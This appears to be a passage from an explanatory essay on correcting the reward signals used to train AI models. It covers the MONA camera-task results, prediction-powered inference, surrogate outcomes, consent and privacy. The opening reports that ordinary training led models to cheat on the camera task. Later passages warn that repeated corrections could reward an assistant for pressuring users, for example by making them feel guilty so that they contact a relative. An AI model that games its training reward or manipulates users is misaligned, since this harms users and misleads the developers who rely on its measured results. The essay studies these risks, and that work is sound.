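*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how well MONA works when the approval comes from a trained model. In the original team's released results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time in the camera task. MONA, with approval calculated from a known good strategy, did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With approval from a trained model, Heath's best run showed no cheating but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run was hundreds of times shorter than the original training, so the assistant may have had too little practice.

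### Correcting forecasts with a follow-up sample

A developer can use outcomes to correct forecasts without rewarding the assistant for each user's reaction. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer makes a forecast for every case, follows up a small random sample, and subtracts the average error found there. With *N* forecasts *f* and *n* followed-up cases with outcomes *y*, the estimate is

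$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Suppose 10,000 forecasts put the average chance of contact at 50%. In a random 400 of these cases chosen for follow-up, the forecasts average 52%, but only 38% of users made contact. The forecasts were 14 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 36%. This is lower than the sample's 38% because the users in the sample happened to have slightly higher forecasts than users in general.

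If the sample is random, the correction removes the average error no matter how poor the forecasts are. Good forecasts also make the estimate more precise. With 400 outcomes and no forecasts, the 95% margin of error would be 4.8 percentage points. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, the margin falls to 4.2 points, as if the developer had about 120 more replies. If the forecasts are uncorrelated with the outcomes, it rises to 5.2 points. A later version of the method avoids this loss of precision by giving weak forecasts less weight.

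Subtracting 0.14 from every forecast would not change which response ranks higher. For that, the developer has to correct each kind of response separately. Suppose the same 10,000 cases divide equally between responses that take the user's side, like A, and responses that suggest a call, like B:

| | Average of 5,000 forecasts | Forecasts in 200 followed-up cases | Outcomes in those cases | Corrected estimate |
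|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like A | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Like B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the quality of the forecasts is unchanged, the interval around that lead extends about 8 points either way, so the developer can't yet tell which kind of response leads to more contact. Training on the original forecasts would have rewarded B for a difference that may not exist.

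These corrections apply to averages, not to individual users. They also go out of date as training changes the responses, so the developer needs a new random sample after each round. Repeated corrections could bring back some of the danger that MONA is meant to avoid, because over many rounds they could favour whatever raises reported contact, including pressure on the user. The assistant can exploit an average over hundreds of people much less than a reward for every call, but the developer should still keep some follow-up answers out of training and use them only to check the result.

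### Outcomes that take months

A developer can't wait six months after every change to learn whether users and their relatives are on good terms, but it can use a surrogate, an earlier measure that stands in for the later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment should provide no further information about the outcome. If the surrogate after a family quarrel is contact within a week, that contact would have to account for the response's entire effect on the relationship.

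A plausible surrogate can fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. Although the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, a large trial found that two of them increased deaths.

Several early measures together can predict a long-term outcome better than one. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) proposed a surrogate index, which uses older data to estimate how a set of early measures predicts the long-term outcome. They tested it on a job training programme in California, where employment over the first six quarters predicted the programme's average effect over nine years.

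For the quarrels, suppose older surveys show that among users who contacted the relative within a week and did not regret it, 70% are on good terms with the relative after six months. The figure is 40% for those who regretted the contact and 50% for those who did not make contact.

| | Contact without regret | Contact with regret | No contact | Predicted on good terms after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
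| After A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 53% |
| After B | 24% | 18% | 58% | 53% |

B leads to 12 points more contact, but the index predicts no long-term advantage, because most of the extra contact is the kind people regret. This prediction depends on the relationships found in the older surveys still holding. They may not if training teaches the assistant to get users to call by making them feel guilty, so the developer should follow some users for the full six months and update the index.

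Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term Measurements* that such studies need to record dates, because ten references to depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one a week for ten weeks may point to a worsening problem. Studies also need to record changes in users' goals, since a user who wanted to make peace with someone in March may want distance from them by June. A model can estimate users' moods between surveys from their messages, but Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations because people don't write down everything they feel.

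### Missing replies, consent and privacy

Prediction-powered inference needs outcomes from a random sample, and inviting users at random isn't enough if many don't reply. Suppose the 400 outcomes come from 1,000 invitations. The true contact rate among those invited could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 600 missing users made contact, to 75%, if all of them did. The usual margin of 4.8 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

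Instead of pursuing all 600, the developer can save money by choosing 60 of them at random and trying much harder to reach them, with phone calls and a larger payment. If nearly all 60 respond and 27% of them made contact, the estimate for everyone invited is 0.4 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.27, or about 31%. The developer can then give these late replies more weight when correcting the forecasts, since each one represents ten people.

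Asking for consent also changes who takes part and how they behave. People who know their conversations are being recorded may reveal less, and those with the most painful quarrels may refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend replacing the single consent form at the start with dynamic consent, which lets people change their permission as a study continues. This suits a six-month follow-up, because a user who agrees to answer questions about a minor quarrel can't know what else they will tell the assistant during those months.

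The sister has not consented to anything. The developer can limit what it learns about her by asking the user whether they contacted her and whether they regret it, without collecting her messages or name. It can also store the answers separately from the conversation and delete the link between the two once it has corrected the forecasts.

Some privacy methods hide even the individual answer. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which a user's device adds random errors before sending anything. For example, the device might send the true answer three times in four and the opposite answer otherwise. If 38% of users made contact, about 44% of the answers received will be "yes". The developer knows the error rate and can work back to 38%:

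$$\frac{0.44-0.25}{0.75-0.25}=0.38$$

No single "yes" proves that a particular user called, but with 400 replies the margin of error doubles from about 5 points to 10. The developer would need about four times as many replies to restore the original precision.
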